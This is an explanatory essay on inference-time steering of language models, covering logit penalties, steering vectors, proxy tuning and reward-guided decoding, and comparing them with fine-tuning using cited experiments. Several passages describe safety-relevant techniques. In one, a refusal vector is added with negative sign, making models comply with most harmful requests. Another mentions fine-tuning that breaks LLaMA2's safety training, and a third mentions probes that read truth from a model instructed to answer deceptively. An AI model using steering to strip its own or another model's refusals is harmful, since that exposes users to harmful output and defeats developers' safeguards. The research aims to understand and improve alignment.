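# Does Steering a Language Model at Inference Change What It Represents or Pursues?

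## What would count as a change inside the model

Inference-time steering is any change to a language model's behaviour made while the model runs, without changing its weights, the numbers set by training that determine how the network computes. Fine-tuning, the usual alternative, changes the weights through further training. Developers use steering to make a model safer or more truthful, give it a certain tone, or stop it answering certain questions, and it needs much less data and computing than fine-tuning. The change in behaviour is easy to see, but it is much harder to tell whether the model has kept its knowledge or whether its choices still tend towards the same outcomes.

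Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked inside Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, for signs that it recognises a name. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They found a feature that responds to basketball players, films, cities and songs about which the model can recall nothing. They then added that feature's direction to the chat version's activity while it processed a question, at about twice the size of the activity already there. The model declined to answer almost every question about unknown names, and also declined one about a well-known basketball player.

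The steered model may still have the fact about the player intact, with something blocking it from the output, or it may be unable to look the fact up while the steering is on. Ferrando and colleagues found some support for the second possibility. The added direction weakened the parts of the network that normally carry facts about a name forward to the place where the answer begins. In either case, the weights have lost nothing, because steering does not change them.

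### How a model produces a token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the input into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The vector for one token at one layer is a hidden state. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, write the step from one layer to the next as a sum:

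$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell$$

The attention term brings in information from earlier positions in the text. The MLP term transforms each position separately and often retrieves facts. Because every layer adds to the running total, a vector added at one layer reaches all the later ones.

After the last layer, the network multiplies the hidden state by a fixed matrix to get the logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. A standard function turns the scores into probabilities, a sampling rule picks a token, and that token joins the input for the next round. The network keeps the results that attention needs from earlier tokens in the KV cache, so later tokens can use them without recomputing them. An edit at one token can therefore influence later, unedited tokens.

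Researchers have two simple ways to read a hidden state. The logit lens applies the model's final matrix to a middle layer and shows which token the model would rank highest if it stopped there. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a property from the hidden state, such as whether a statement is true. Both can reveal information that the output does not show. *What do your logits know?* (2026) cites probes that recovered the correct answer from models that gave a made-up one.

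### Where an intervention can act

Pan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models*, sort such methods by whether they act before, during or after decoding, the token-by-token production of text. Their "during" group includes edits to both hidden states and logits. Separating the two is better for judging what has changed inside a model, because the network has already finished processing a token when it produces the logits. The table lists the methods from outermost to innermost.

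| What the intervention changes | Example | Hidden states behind the current token | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice among finished outputs | Generate ten answers and keep the one a scorer rates highest | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Logits | Lower the scores of certain words before sampling | Unchanged at that step; later ones differ once a different word has joined the input | Unchanged |
| Prompt | Add an instruction to decline certain questions | Changed, through attention to the added text | Unchanged |
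| Activations | Add a vector to the hidden states at one layer | Changed from that layer onwards | Unchanged |
| Weights | Fine-tune on examples of declining | Changed on any input that engages the altered weights | Changed |

Decoding-time steering changes only the scores of tokens or how they are chosen. Activation steering changes the model's hidden states, usually by adding a steering vector. This vector is often the average difference between the hidden states for two contrasting sets of examples.

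The categories in these rows overlap somewhat. Prompting changes the input, but Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, treat it as a form of activation steering. They find that it acts strongly on some tokens and barely affects others, whereas a common steering vector pushes every chosen token by the same amount. Changes to activations and changes to weights also overlap. Ferrando and colleagues also edited Gemma's weights so that no component could write along the unknown-name direction, and refusals fell sharply. This edit is permanent and required no training, but it uses the same direction as the steering vector. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) links weight changes and activation changes algebraically.

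### Representations, beliefs and aims

Any of these interventions might change what the model represents on a given input, its knowledge or beliefs, or the goals its choices serve, and each kind of change needs its own measurement.

A change in **representation** is the easiest to define. It is a difference in the hidden states, or in what a probe reads from them, when the same text is run with and without steering. Activation steering is certain to produce some difference because it adds a vector to the hidden states. The difference matters only if the model uses what changed, and a probe cannot show that. The probe may detect a property that merely accompanies the one of interest, or information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

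In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured how much the features a probe reads overlap with those that drive a model's answer. They took a probe that reads truth from the hidden states of Gemma 2 9B while the model is instructed to answer deceptively, and split its direction into sparse-autoencoder features. Of the 100 features most aligned with the probe, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's True/False answer was most sensitive. Deleting 16 features that ranked high on both measures flipped 13% of answers, and deleting 54 flipped 27%. Deleting 16 that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, compared with 1% for random features. On held-out data, the difference between the shared and probe-only features shrank to 12% against 8.5%. The probe-only features therefore have some effect on the answer, but they are poor guides to what drives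 it.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the reverse mismatch in image models that count objects. Swapping some middle-layer states between images changed the count, although probes could recover little information about the count from those states.

A better test sets a feature to a value that occurs naturally. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, applied this test to the Gemma case. When they repeated the original steering, the share of unknown-name questions on which the model declined to answer or said it didn't know rose from 33% to 79%. They then set the feature to a value near the top of its natural range, at the name's last token only, and the share rose by 1.5 percentage points, within the margin of error. Setting it at that token to the extreme value that steering reaches raised the share by 12 points.

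They also paired each question about a known name with a matched question about an unknown one. Let $r_K$ and $r_U$ be the rates of declining on the known-name and unknown-name questions, and let $r_{K \leftarrow U}$ be the rate on the known-name questions once each has received the feature's value from its unknown-name partner. Then

$$s = \frac{r_{K \leftarrow U} - r_K}{r_U - r_K}$$

is the fraction of the natural difference that the feature reproduces when copied in. A companion measure copies the value the other way and asks how much of the difference disappears. The unknown-name feature scored 0.12 and 0.07, neither clearly above zero. A set of 147 features for grammatical agreement in another small model scored about 0.95 on both, so the test can find a feature that matters.

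Scope probably explains much of the difference between this result and the sharp drop in refusals from the weight edit. When Che and Li removed a different direction, one for refusing instructions, at a single layer and token, refusals fell by 5 or 6 points. When they removed it at every layer and position, refusals fell by 45 points. Later layers can also compensate for a local deletion. Still, given the first result, we can't infer that a vector works through whatever the model ordinarily uses to say "I don't know" just because it produces that answer.

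Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, give **belief** a measurable meaning. They used 500 cases in each of three settings: deciding whether to test a patient for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game of hidden roles, and predicting the result of a social-science experiment. For each case, they gave a model 16 prompts, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They assumed that all 16 answers reflected a single degree of belief between 0 and 1, estimated it from some of the answers, and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked the held-out answers correctly about 80 to 95% of the time. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models, so "belief" describes less of their behavior.

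On this definition, steering has changed a belief when the inferred number changes and answers to differently framed questions change with it. If the model answers "I don't know" when asked directly for the player's birthplace but still bets correctly on it, steering has changed only one kind of answer. The fact is then latent knowledge, which can be recovered from hidden states or by other questioning even though ordinary output does not show it. Further tests are needed to measure how far a belief carries into related reasoning and survives challenge, which is sometimes called belief depth.

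**Aims** are harder again. A goal, for present purposes, is an outcome that a model's choices keep favouring when the situation and the available means change, and the word implies nothing about experience. It is a special case of a disposition, meaning what a model would do across a range of situations, including ones nobody has tried. Smolin and Wilder start from a philosophical position on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if supposing so, and supposing it rational, predicts its actions well enough. Their equation for a yes-or-no decision shows how belief and preference can come apart:

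$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(\text{act}) = \alpha + \beta\,\text{logit}(z)$$

Here $z$ is the degree of belief, the logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the threshold, the level of belief at which the model acts half the time. Suppose a steered model recommends fewer kidney tests. If $z$ has fallen, the model now rates the disease less likely. If $z$ is unchanged and the threshold has risen, the model now needs a higher degree of belief to recommend a test, so it weighs missing the disease against testing unnecessarily in a different way. A threshold in a single decision is not enough to show a goal. To show one, a tester has to block the usual route to an outcome and see whether the model finds another.

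### Which "model" has changed

In everyday use, "the model" can mean several things, including the weights, which are a file stored on disk, and the weights together with the current context, which is everything the network has read and written in the conversation. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) makes finer philosophical distinctions, comparing the weights, the hardware running them, the model as it runs on one conversation, and the chain that results when one model takes over a conversation from another.

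Two copies of a model with identical weights and the same starting question can come to hold different beliefs, in the sense just defined, without any steering. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times and asked for a probability after each stretch of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers on a given case depended on which stretch of reasoning came before.

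The third object is the deployed system. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) defines it as a model, a harness, an environment and a user, where the harness includes the prompts, memory, tools and checks around the model. Steering code fits this definition of the harness, so adding it can change outcomes without changing the model's weights.

Steering can therefore change how a deployed system behaves without changing the model's weights. In the Gemma case, the weights stay the same, but the system declines 79% of the unknown-name questions with the vector running, up from 33% without it, and that is the behaviour that matters to its users. Anyone who runs the same weights without the vector gets the old behaviour back. Within a conversation, however, steering can still have an effect after the vector is turned off, because a steered "I don't know" remains part of the network's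 input.

### Two starting views

Many people initially think that steering acts only on the surface while fine-tuning changes the model itself, and they have good reasons. Steering leaves the weights unchanged, and Pan and colleagues list better preservation of the original knowledge as an advantage of training-free methods, while fine-tuning may overwrite what a model learned earlier.

The claim about fine-tuning has weaker support. The same survey cites URIAL, a method that adds three worked examples and a set of standing instructions to the prompt. With it, a model without alignment training performs as well as fine-tuned ones, and sometimes better. If so little text can replace fine-tuning, fine-tuning may not change the model deeply. The Gemma case may be further evidence of this. Ferrando and colleagues found their features with a tool trained on the base model, and those features still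 controlled refusals in the chat version. They suggest that fine-tuning repurposed an existing mechanism.

On the rival view, steering and fine-tuning are both forms of adaptation and differ in degree. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) define adaptation as any systematic method that reliably modifies behaviour to meet new requirements, whatever the mechanism. They compare methods on eight criteria, and the table gives their ratings for four kinds of method. LoRA is a kind of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources and adds a small low-rank update to the weights. "Vector steering" here uses vectors built from differences between examples. A plus marks a strength commonly shown in the literature, a minus marks a regular limitation, and a zero marks mixed or thin evidence.

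| Criterion | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Prompting | Vector steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability: stable results on similar inputs | + | + | 0 | + |
| Generalisation: carries over to new settings | + | + | 0 | 0 |
| Specificity: leaves other behaviour alone | − | 0 | 0 | + |
| Compute efficiency | − | + | + | + |
| Data efficiency | − | 0 | + | + |
| Composability: combines with other changes | − | + | + | 0 |
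| Usability | − | − | + | 0 |
| Reversibility | − | + | + | + |

Ostermann and colleagues based their ratings on earlier studies, ran no new experiments, and call the ratings "indicative rather than definitive". Some are debatable. For example, they give LoRA a plus for composability, although they also write that combining several LoRA updates cleanly remains difficult. They distinguish the mechanisms of fine-tuning and steering, describing fine-tuning as reshaping a landscape of possible behaviour and steering as deflecting the path through it. None of their eight criteria covers a method's effect on the model's knowledge or aims.

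*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers firmer support for a difference in degree. The researchers applied steering vectors, LoRA and direct weight updates to two mid-sized models and varied the strength of each. The curves had much the same shape across methods and models. As strength increased, the models' tendency to express the target concept grew and then levelled off, while their ability to answer coherently and relevantly was highest with little or no intervention. These curves are based on output probabilities, and two models could have similar curves while storing different knowledge.

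Developers can remove a LoRA update as cleanly as a steering vector, and anyone who kept the original weights can undo full fine-tuning as well. Reversibility, often the first argument for calling steering superficial, therefore can't settle whether steering is shallower than fine-tuning or differs from it only in degree. It would be more informative to compare the two interventions while they are active. For example, one developer could steer Gemma to decline questions about basketball players, and another could fine-tune it to decline equally often. If steering is shallower, rephrased questions, bets and probes should recover facts about the players much more readily from the steered model than from the fine-tuned one. If the interventions differ only in degree, the facts should be about as easy to recover from either model.

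## What steering the choice of words leaves unchanged

Suppose a developer makes Gemma decline questions about basketball players by changing only its logits. This steering happens after the network has finished computing, so the hidden states on any given text are the same with or without it. That part of the comparison with fine-tuning therefore needs no experiment.

### The same text gives the same hidden states

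Let $h$ be the last token's final hidden state, $W$ the matrix that turns it into logits, and $b$ the adjustment that the steering code adds to them. The softmax function turns the adjusted scores into probabilities $p$:

$$h = f(\text{text}), \qquad p = \text{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

Here $f$ stands for everything the network computes before the logits. Since $f$ does not depend on $b$, changing $b$ cannot alter $h$. It also cannot alter the hidden states in earlier layers or at earlier tokens, so the KV cache for those tokens stays the same. Choosing among finished samples cannot alter any of these states either, because it happens after the network has generated every candidate.

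Suppose the input asks for the capital of France and the vocabulary contains only three words. The softmax raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results. The developer then subtracts 3 from the logit for "Paris".

| Next word | Logit | Probability | Steered logit | Steered probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 2 | 0.67 | −1 | 0.09 |
| Lyon | 1 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.67 |
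| Nice | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.24 |

The system now answers "Lyon" two times out of three, although the hidden state still favours "Paris". A probe that could previously read the right answer from that state still can. "Lyon" also remains about 2.7 times as likely as "Nice", because the penalty contains no information about either.

This guarantee covers every text, including those nobody has tried. No amount of testing could give the same assurance about a steering vector or a fine-tuned model. The guarantee also means that a probe run on a fixed text must give the same readings with and without decoding-time steering, so a match in this common test shows only that the code does what its developer described.

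### When the chosen word joins the input

Once the system has answered "Lyon", the network reads that word instead of "Paris", so its later hidden states differ, but they are still the states the unsteered network would have given the same words. An evaluator can check this by saving the transcript, running it through the network without the steering code, and comparing the hidden states at each position with those from the steered run. Any difference beyond rounding error means that the intervention changes more of the network's computation than its developer said. Activation steering fails this check because its added vector is meant to produce hidden states that the text alone does not.

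The unsteered network might hardly ever write such a text itself. After "Lyon" it may defend the answer, correct it or disown the word, and users of the ordinary model would seldom see these reactions. But the steering only changed which texts the network had to continue and did not create the reactions.

Those texts can matter a great deal because a model's earlier reasoning affects the probabilities it states later, as Smolin and Wilder found. If steering shifts the reasoning, the belief inferred from later answers can shift too, just as it would if the unsteered network read the same reasoning. Deleting the steered passage from the context and recomputing removes the effect, which persists only through that text.

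Steering the choice of words does not change the network's next-word scores on any text, so the network's own dispositions, harmful or helpful, are unchanged. Only the system around it gains a new disposition, to name Lyon when someone asks for the capital of France. Even that change may be narrower than it looks. With "Paris" penalised, a real model could still write "the city on the Seine", which gives the user the same information. A penalty on words blocks only the wordings its developer thought of. A scorer that judges the meaning of whole answers can block more of them, but it also leaves the network's own scores unchanged.

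### The main methods

The simplest method is **best-of-N selection**, in which the model writes N complete answers and the system returns the one a separate scorer rates highest. Suppose a model declines a certain question one time in ten, and the scorer always rates refusals highest. With ten samples, the chance of at least one refusal is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, so the system declines about 65% of the time. The model still writes every answer unaided, so the method can't return an answer the model never writes. The results are also only as good as the scorer's ratings, which may be wrong on unfamiliar inputs.

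**Reward-guided decoding** intervenes while the answer is still unfinished. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, use a value model, a second network that estimates from a partial answer how highly a scorer would rate the finished one. At each steered step, it assesses the few tokens that the main network ranks highest and reweights them:

$$\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\; e^{\,w V(x,\, y_{\le t})}$$

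Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far, $y_t$ is the candidate next token, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the unsteered model's probability, $V$ is the value model's estimate and $w$ sets the steering strength.

**Proxy tuning** takes its adjustment from a pair of smaller language models. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, ran a large untuned model alongside a small model in two versions, one tuned and one untuned, and combined their logits $s$ at every step:

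$$p = \text{softmax}\left(s_{\text{large}} + s_{\text{small, tuned}} - s_{\text{small, untuned}}\right)$$

Here $b$ is the difference between the small models' scores. If tuning raised the small model's score for beginning a reply with "I cannot", the large model's score for those words rises by the same amount. The models must share a vocabulary, but the method doesn't require access to the large model's weights.

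### What training with a reward aims at

Developers often fine-tune a model by rewarding good answers while penalising it for moving too far from where it started. They measure that movement with the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they separate. For a prompt $x$, training tries to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \text{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

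where $r(x,y)$ is the reward for the complete answer $y$, $\pi$ is the model in training and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from the original, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, restate the standard solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

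$Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The result follows because the quantity to maximise equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. Training cannot affect the first term, and the second is highest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

Suppose the original model complies with a request 90% of the time and declines 10%, and the reward is 0 for complying and 1 for declining. With $\beta = 0.5$, the weight on declining is $0.1 \times e^2 \approx 0.74$ and the weight on complying is 0.9, so the ideal tuned model declines 45% of the time. With $\beta = 0.25$, it declines 86% of the time.

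An answer with zero probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ also has zero probability under $\pi^*$. In this idealised form, reward training, like steering the choice of words, reweights answers the original model could already give. The original model's habits also persist. With $\beta = 0.5$, complying is still the likelier response even though it receives a lower reward. In *Alignment-Aware Decoding*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) use this point to argue for steering models that developers have already tuned. At each step, their method considers only tokens that are sufficiently likely under the tuned model and picks the one whose probability rose by the largest factor during tuning. Across six preference datasets and four models, its output received higher average scores from a reward model than the tuned model's ordinary output, best-of-2 selection or a method closely related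 to proxy tuning.

The formula also connects models tuned with different penalties. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, proved that they are all geometric mixtures of the original model and any one tuned model. If $\pi^*_\beta$ is the optimum for penalty $\beta$, then

$$\pi^*_{\beta/\lambda}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1-\lambda}\;\pi^*_{\beta}(y \mid x)^{\,\lambda}$$

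Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the original model and $\lambda = 1$ the tuned one, while larger values amplify the effect of the tuning. In the example, the odds of declining are 0.111 in the original model and 0.821 in the model tuned with $\beta = 0.5$. Taking $\lambda = 2$ gives odds of $0.821^2 / 0.111 \approx 6.07$, or a probability of 86%, the same as tuning with $\beta = 0.25$. Someone who has both models can therefore work out what a more strongly tuned model would do without training it.

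### One distribution, two kinds of system

The formula for $\pi^*$ specifies only how often each answer should come out, not the weights or hidden states that produce it. A developer can train the weights until the network produces answers at those rates directly, or leave the weights alone and reweight the network's outputs. If both methods succeed, nobody can tell the two systems apart from their answers alone, however many prompts they try.

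Tomihari and Sato worked through a case where both routes are practical. They set the reward to the logarithm of the original model's own probability for an answer. The optimum is then the power distribution, proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\alpha}$ with $\alpha = 1 + 1/\beta$, which makes likely answers even more likely. One way to sample from it is to repeatedly rewrite the end of an answer and accept or reject each new version according to its probability, which takes a lot of computing but no training. The other way is to collect such samples once and fine-tune the model on them.

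The researchers tested repeated rewriting and a LoRA update on a 7-billion-parameter maths model, using MATH500, 500 competition-style problems. Under ordinary sampling, the model solved 51% of them. Repeated rewriting raised this to 71% with the weights unchanged. A LoRA update trained on samples for 500 other problems reached 64% under ordinary sampling, and 72% when the researchers also sharpened each token's probabilities. Equal scores do not prove that two systems give the same answers equally often, but someone who saw only the 71% and 72% scores could not tell which came from the network with changed weights. Similarly, several groups have trained models to reproduce the choices of best-of-N selection in a single attempt.

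Whether steering changes the network itself matters when somebody removes the steering. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, fine-tuned the chat version of LLaMA2 7B, an open model from Meta, on a small dataset known to break its safety training. On 100 harmful requests, the share of answers with the worst possible harmfulness rating rose from 0% to 96%. They then added a correction that reads only the model's highest logits and adjusts the scores, and the share fell to 8%. The corrected system's answers are fairly safe, but the fine-tuned network is unchanged, so removing the correction would bring back the 96% rate.

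An evaluator can't tell such systems apart from their answers alone, but could do so by switching off the steering code or by comparing hidden states with the original network's on the same text. The amount of computation is a weaker clue, since proxy tuning runs three networks and best-of-N generates many answers for each one it returns.

### What choosing one token at a time misses

The optimum $\pi^*$ is a distribution over complete answers, whereas a language model writes one token at a time. To follow $\pi^*$ exactly, the system would have to choose each token according to

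$$\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\;\mathbb{E}\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)\right]$$

where the average runs over all the ways $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ might finish the answer after that token. There are far too many to add up. A value model replaces the average with a learned estimate, and other methods leave it out.

The power distribution raises the probability of each whole answer to a power, which gives a different result from raising each next-token probability to that power. Suppose a model is equally likely to start an answer with A or B. After A, it has only one way to continue, and after B it has ten equally likely ways. Squaring the probabilities of the two first tokens leaves them equal. Squaring the probabilities of whole answers gives $0.5^2 = 0.25$ for the answer that starts with A and $10 \times 0.05^2 = 0.025$ in total for those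 that start with B, so A should come up 91% of the time. Tomihari and Sato proved that the discrepancy always depends on how spread out the continuations are, which the next-token probabilities do not show.

In practice, the loss is sometimes small. On MATH500, sharpening each token separately took the unchanged model from 51% to 68%, most of the way to the 71% it reached with whole answers. Decoding-time realignment also works token by token, by mixing logits:

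$$p = \text{softmax}\left(\lambda\, s_{\text{tuned}} + (1-\lambda)\, s_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

To test the approximation, Liu and colleagues trained separate summarising models at a range of penalties and compared them with the mixtures on 1,000 Reddit posts, using a larger language model to judge the summaries. The mixtures and the retrained models won about equally often against the original, even for some values of $\lambda$ above 1. But the approximation has limits. At $\lambda = 10$, a chat model warning against making fake credit cards began to run words together and lose coherence.

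### How much of fine-tuning it can reproduce

Chen and colleagues ran the strictest test of how much of tuning's effect a model can reproduce with its hidden states fixed. They froze everything in an untuned model except the final matrix $W$, and trained a correction $\Delta W$ to that matrix to match the next-token probabilities of the model's tuned version. This is technically fine-tuning, because $W$ is part of the weights, but the new logits are $Wh + \Delta W h$, so it has the same effect as steering with $b = \Delta W h$. Every hidden state stays the same for a given text. They called what the correction could capture "superficial knowledge".

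In the table, each cell gives the untuned model, the same model with the correction, and the fully tuned model.

| Model | Maths problems solved | Worst-rated answers to harmful requests | Answers both true and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 7B | 4% / 14% / 23% | 66% / 0% / 0% | 34% / 66% / 68% |
| LLaMA2 13B | 7% / 23% / 32% | 80% / 0% / 0% | 23% / 55% / 71% |
| Mistral 7B | 22% / 28% / 44% | 92% / 12% / 6% | 33% / 64% / 75% |
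| Qwen 3B | 64% / 67% / 72% | 29% / 0% / 0% | 40% / 65% / 74% |

The correction reproduced nearly all of the change in safety, and toxic output fell to zero in every model. It reproduced much less of the gain in maths, with an average of 58% for the two LLaMA2 models and only about 25% for Mistral and 38% for Qwen. The researchers trained the correction on questions from the same four datasets they used for testing, so these results may overstate how well it works.

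The corrected model still made mistakes in Chen and colleagues' examples. In a problem about the cost of pastries, it set out the steps in the tuned model's style and got each item right, but added 204, 160 and 330 to make 894, where the tuned model wrote 694. In another problem, it missed that a runner trains three times a week. The correction matched the tuned model's probabilities almost perfectly over the first ten or so tokens, which set a reply's tone, and less well later on. Chen and colleagues conclude that reasoning and combining information need changes deeper in the network. That is plausible, but the test shows only that a linear correction could not recover the right digit from those hidden states, and a more flexible method might.

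Hu and colleagues steered with a value model as large as the network it guides, and only where the network was uncertain, with its probability spread over several tokens. Ratings from a separate reward model usually peaked when they steered between 20% and 80% of tokens, and steering more sometimes made the answers worse. With 20% to 40% of tokens steered, untuned Qwen3 models matched or beat the officially tuned versions on most of the tests of harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty. Untuned Llama 3 models caught up only on harmlessness, which the researchers attributed to their weaker writing. These scores need some caution because the reward model that graded the answers belongs to the same family as the one that supplied the training signal, although Hu and colleagues found similar trends when GPT-4o did the grading.

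Prompts can recover much of the same behaviour, but they change the hidden states. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025) gave untuned models worked examples and rough hints about content. The untuned models' replies were as similar to those of tuned models as the tuned models' replies were to one another.

Reasoning is the harder case, and the evidence on it conflicts. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by a team at Alibaba, compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with versions fine-tuned by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Given the same text, the tuned and untuned models had almost identical next-token probabilities at more than 83% of positions for one training method and more than 98% for another. The team then had the untuned model solve problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, but used a tuned model's token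 wherever the two models differed enough. Replacing about 4% of tokens raised accuracy from 8% to 25%, the level of one tuned model. With tokens from a stronger tuned model, replacing about 8% raised accuracy to 44%. Putting a similar share of the untuned model's tokens into the tuned models' solutions lowered their accuracy to about 8%.

The untuned network can evidently generate most of a good solution, but it did not produce the critical tokens itself. The tuned network had to process every step to supply them. When the team instead fine-tuned the same model to imitate written solutions, the differences were larger and spread through the whole response.

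Other researchers have tried to do without the tuned network altogether. According to *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), sampling from the power distribution of an untuned model matches and sometimes beats a leading reinforcement-learning method. But *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) reports that on harder competition problems, power sampling from a 4-billion-parameter model did worse than ordinary sampling, and reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers did consistently better than either. Power sampling favours outputs to which the model already assigns high probability, while the reward adds outside information about which answers are right. The result shows that this information is valuable, but it leaves open whether the weights have to change for a system to use it, since best-of-N selection with a reliable checker would use it too.

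Fine-tuning may also make an ability easier to reach. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measures the length of the shortest program that gets a model to perform a task well. After pre-training alone, strong performance was possible but often took a program of megabytes or even gigabytes, while after further training less than a kilobyte was enough. By this measure, an untuned model can have an ability that a simple steering method can't reach.

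### Where added knowledge comes from

Proxy tuning provided early evidence, in January 2024, about how steering affects knowledge. Liu and colleagues used tuned and untuned 7-billion-parameter models to steer LLaMA2 70B, which closed 88% of the average gap between the untuned 70B model and its official chat version. The steered model again lagged in maths, solving 32% of problems against the chat version's 52%. But on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, 92% of its answers were true, compared with 86% for the chat version. Liu and colleagues suggest that steering may preserve knowledge that fine-tuning damages.

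Their other results make this less certain. When the same questions were multiple-choice, the chat version did better than the steered model, at 68% against 59%. A model can also avoid falsehoods by claiming less. As the researchers steered the 13B model more strongly, its answers became steadily more truthful, but they were most informative at a fairly low strength. Steering most increased the probability of words in phrases such as "There is no scientific" and "is a common myth", which change how the model handles a question without adding facts about its subject. In maths solutions, steering raised the probability of tokens that set up a calculation more than twice as much as it did for tokens that give the result.

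Steering can still bring new facts into a system. Liu and colleagues trained a 7B model on recent news articles and used it to steer GPT-3.5, whose training data ended in September 2021. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about later events rose from 54.2% to 56.5%. The new facts came from the small model, and GPT-3.5 was not trained on them.

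## What steering the activations changes, and what remains when it is switched off

Activation steering changes the hidden states, so it lacks the guarantee that comes with adjusting only the logits. Experiments are needed to find out what the change consists of and whether it ends when the steering stops.

### Building and adding the vector

The usual recipe needs only two sets of prompts. To make a vector for refusal, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests through a model and recorded the hidden state at one layer, at a token just after the request. They then subtracted the average for the harmless requests from the average for the harmful ones:

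$$s = \frac{1}{128}\sum_{p\,\in\,\text{harmful}} h_\ell(p)\; -\; \frac{1}{128}\sum_{q\,\in\,\text{harmless}} h_\ell(q)$$

Averaging cancels much of what is specific to each request, such as its topic, and leaves the overall differences between the two sets. Besides refusal, the vector may therefore carry the harmfulness of the requests, or an accidental difference in their length or style.

The researchers computed vectors at many layers and positions and kept the best, from layer 15 in Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 in Llama 3.2 3B and layer 20 in Qwen 3 8B. While the model ran, they added the vector at that layer for every token of the prompt and the answer:

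$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha s$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the steering strength. The models complied with at most 3% of 100 harmless requests when $\alpha$ was positive, and with 80% to 85% of 100 harmful ones when it was negative. An $\alpha$ that is too small has no visible effect, and one that is too large makes the model write nonsense.

The next layer has the same weights as before but receives a different input. Its attention and MLP parts therefore produce different outputs, marked here with a prime:

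$$h'_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + \alpha s + \text{Attn}'_{\ell+1} + \text{MLP}'_{\ell+1}$$

The running total carries both the vector and the altered outputs up to the logits. The layers below the steered one still compute exactly what they would from the text alone.

### How the vector changes the answer

Attention scores set how much each earlier token counts, and attention values are the information those tokens pass on. To see which of these refusal steering depends on, Cheng and colleagues blocked the vector's influence on one part of the network at a time and measured how much the steering effect shrank, averaged over the three models.

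| What the researchers blocked | Loss of steering effect |
|---|---|
| All changes to attention scores | 9% |
| All changes to attention values | 64% |
| The vector's direct contribution to attention values | 47% |
| The vector's direct contribution to the MLPs | 45% |

The vector thus works mostly by changing what information the network moves and transforms, while the network still attends to mostly the same tokens. The researchers also passed one vector through the value weights of individual attention heads, the units that make up each attention layer, and read the results with the logit lens. The result for one head in Gemma included words such as "prohibition" and "forbidding", although applying the logit lens directly to the vector produced only unrelated fragments.

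About 10% of the connections between components were enough to recover 85% of the effect. Two other refusal vectors, which the researchers trained instead of averaging, pointed in rather different directions but used over 90% of the same connections. These results come from small models and from refusal, which is unusually easy to steer, so other behaviours may work differently. Steering can also do harm by changing attention scores. In *Don't Lose Focus* (2026), the component of a vector that most disturbed attention added little to truthfulness but caused 63% of the loss in general ability.

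A vector can also produce an answer without putting the network into the state from which it would naturally give that answer. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) first built a case where an edit does produce such a state. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to follow a series of moves and write down its location after each one. They then edited the hidden state behind one written location to encode a different location, without changing the visible text. In two versions of the task, the model worked out the next step from the edited location 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% after similar edits in random directions. When they changed the next move, the answer changed to match, so the edit had given the model a new location to compute from, not just a new answer.

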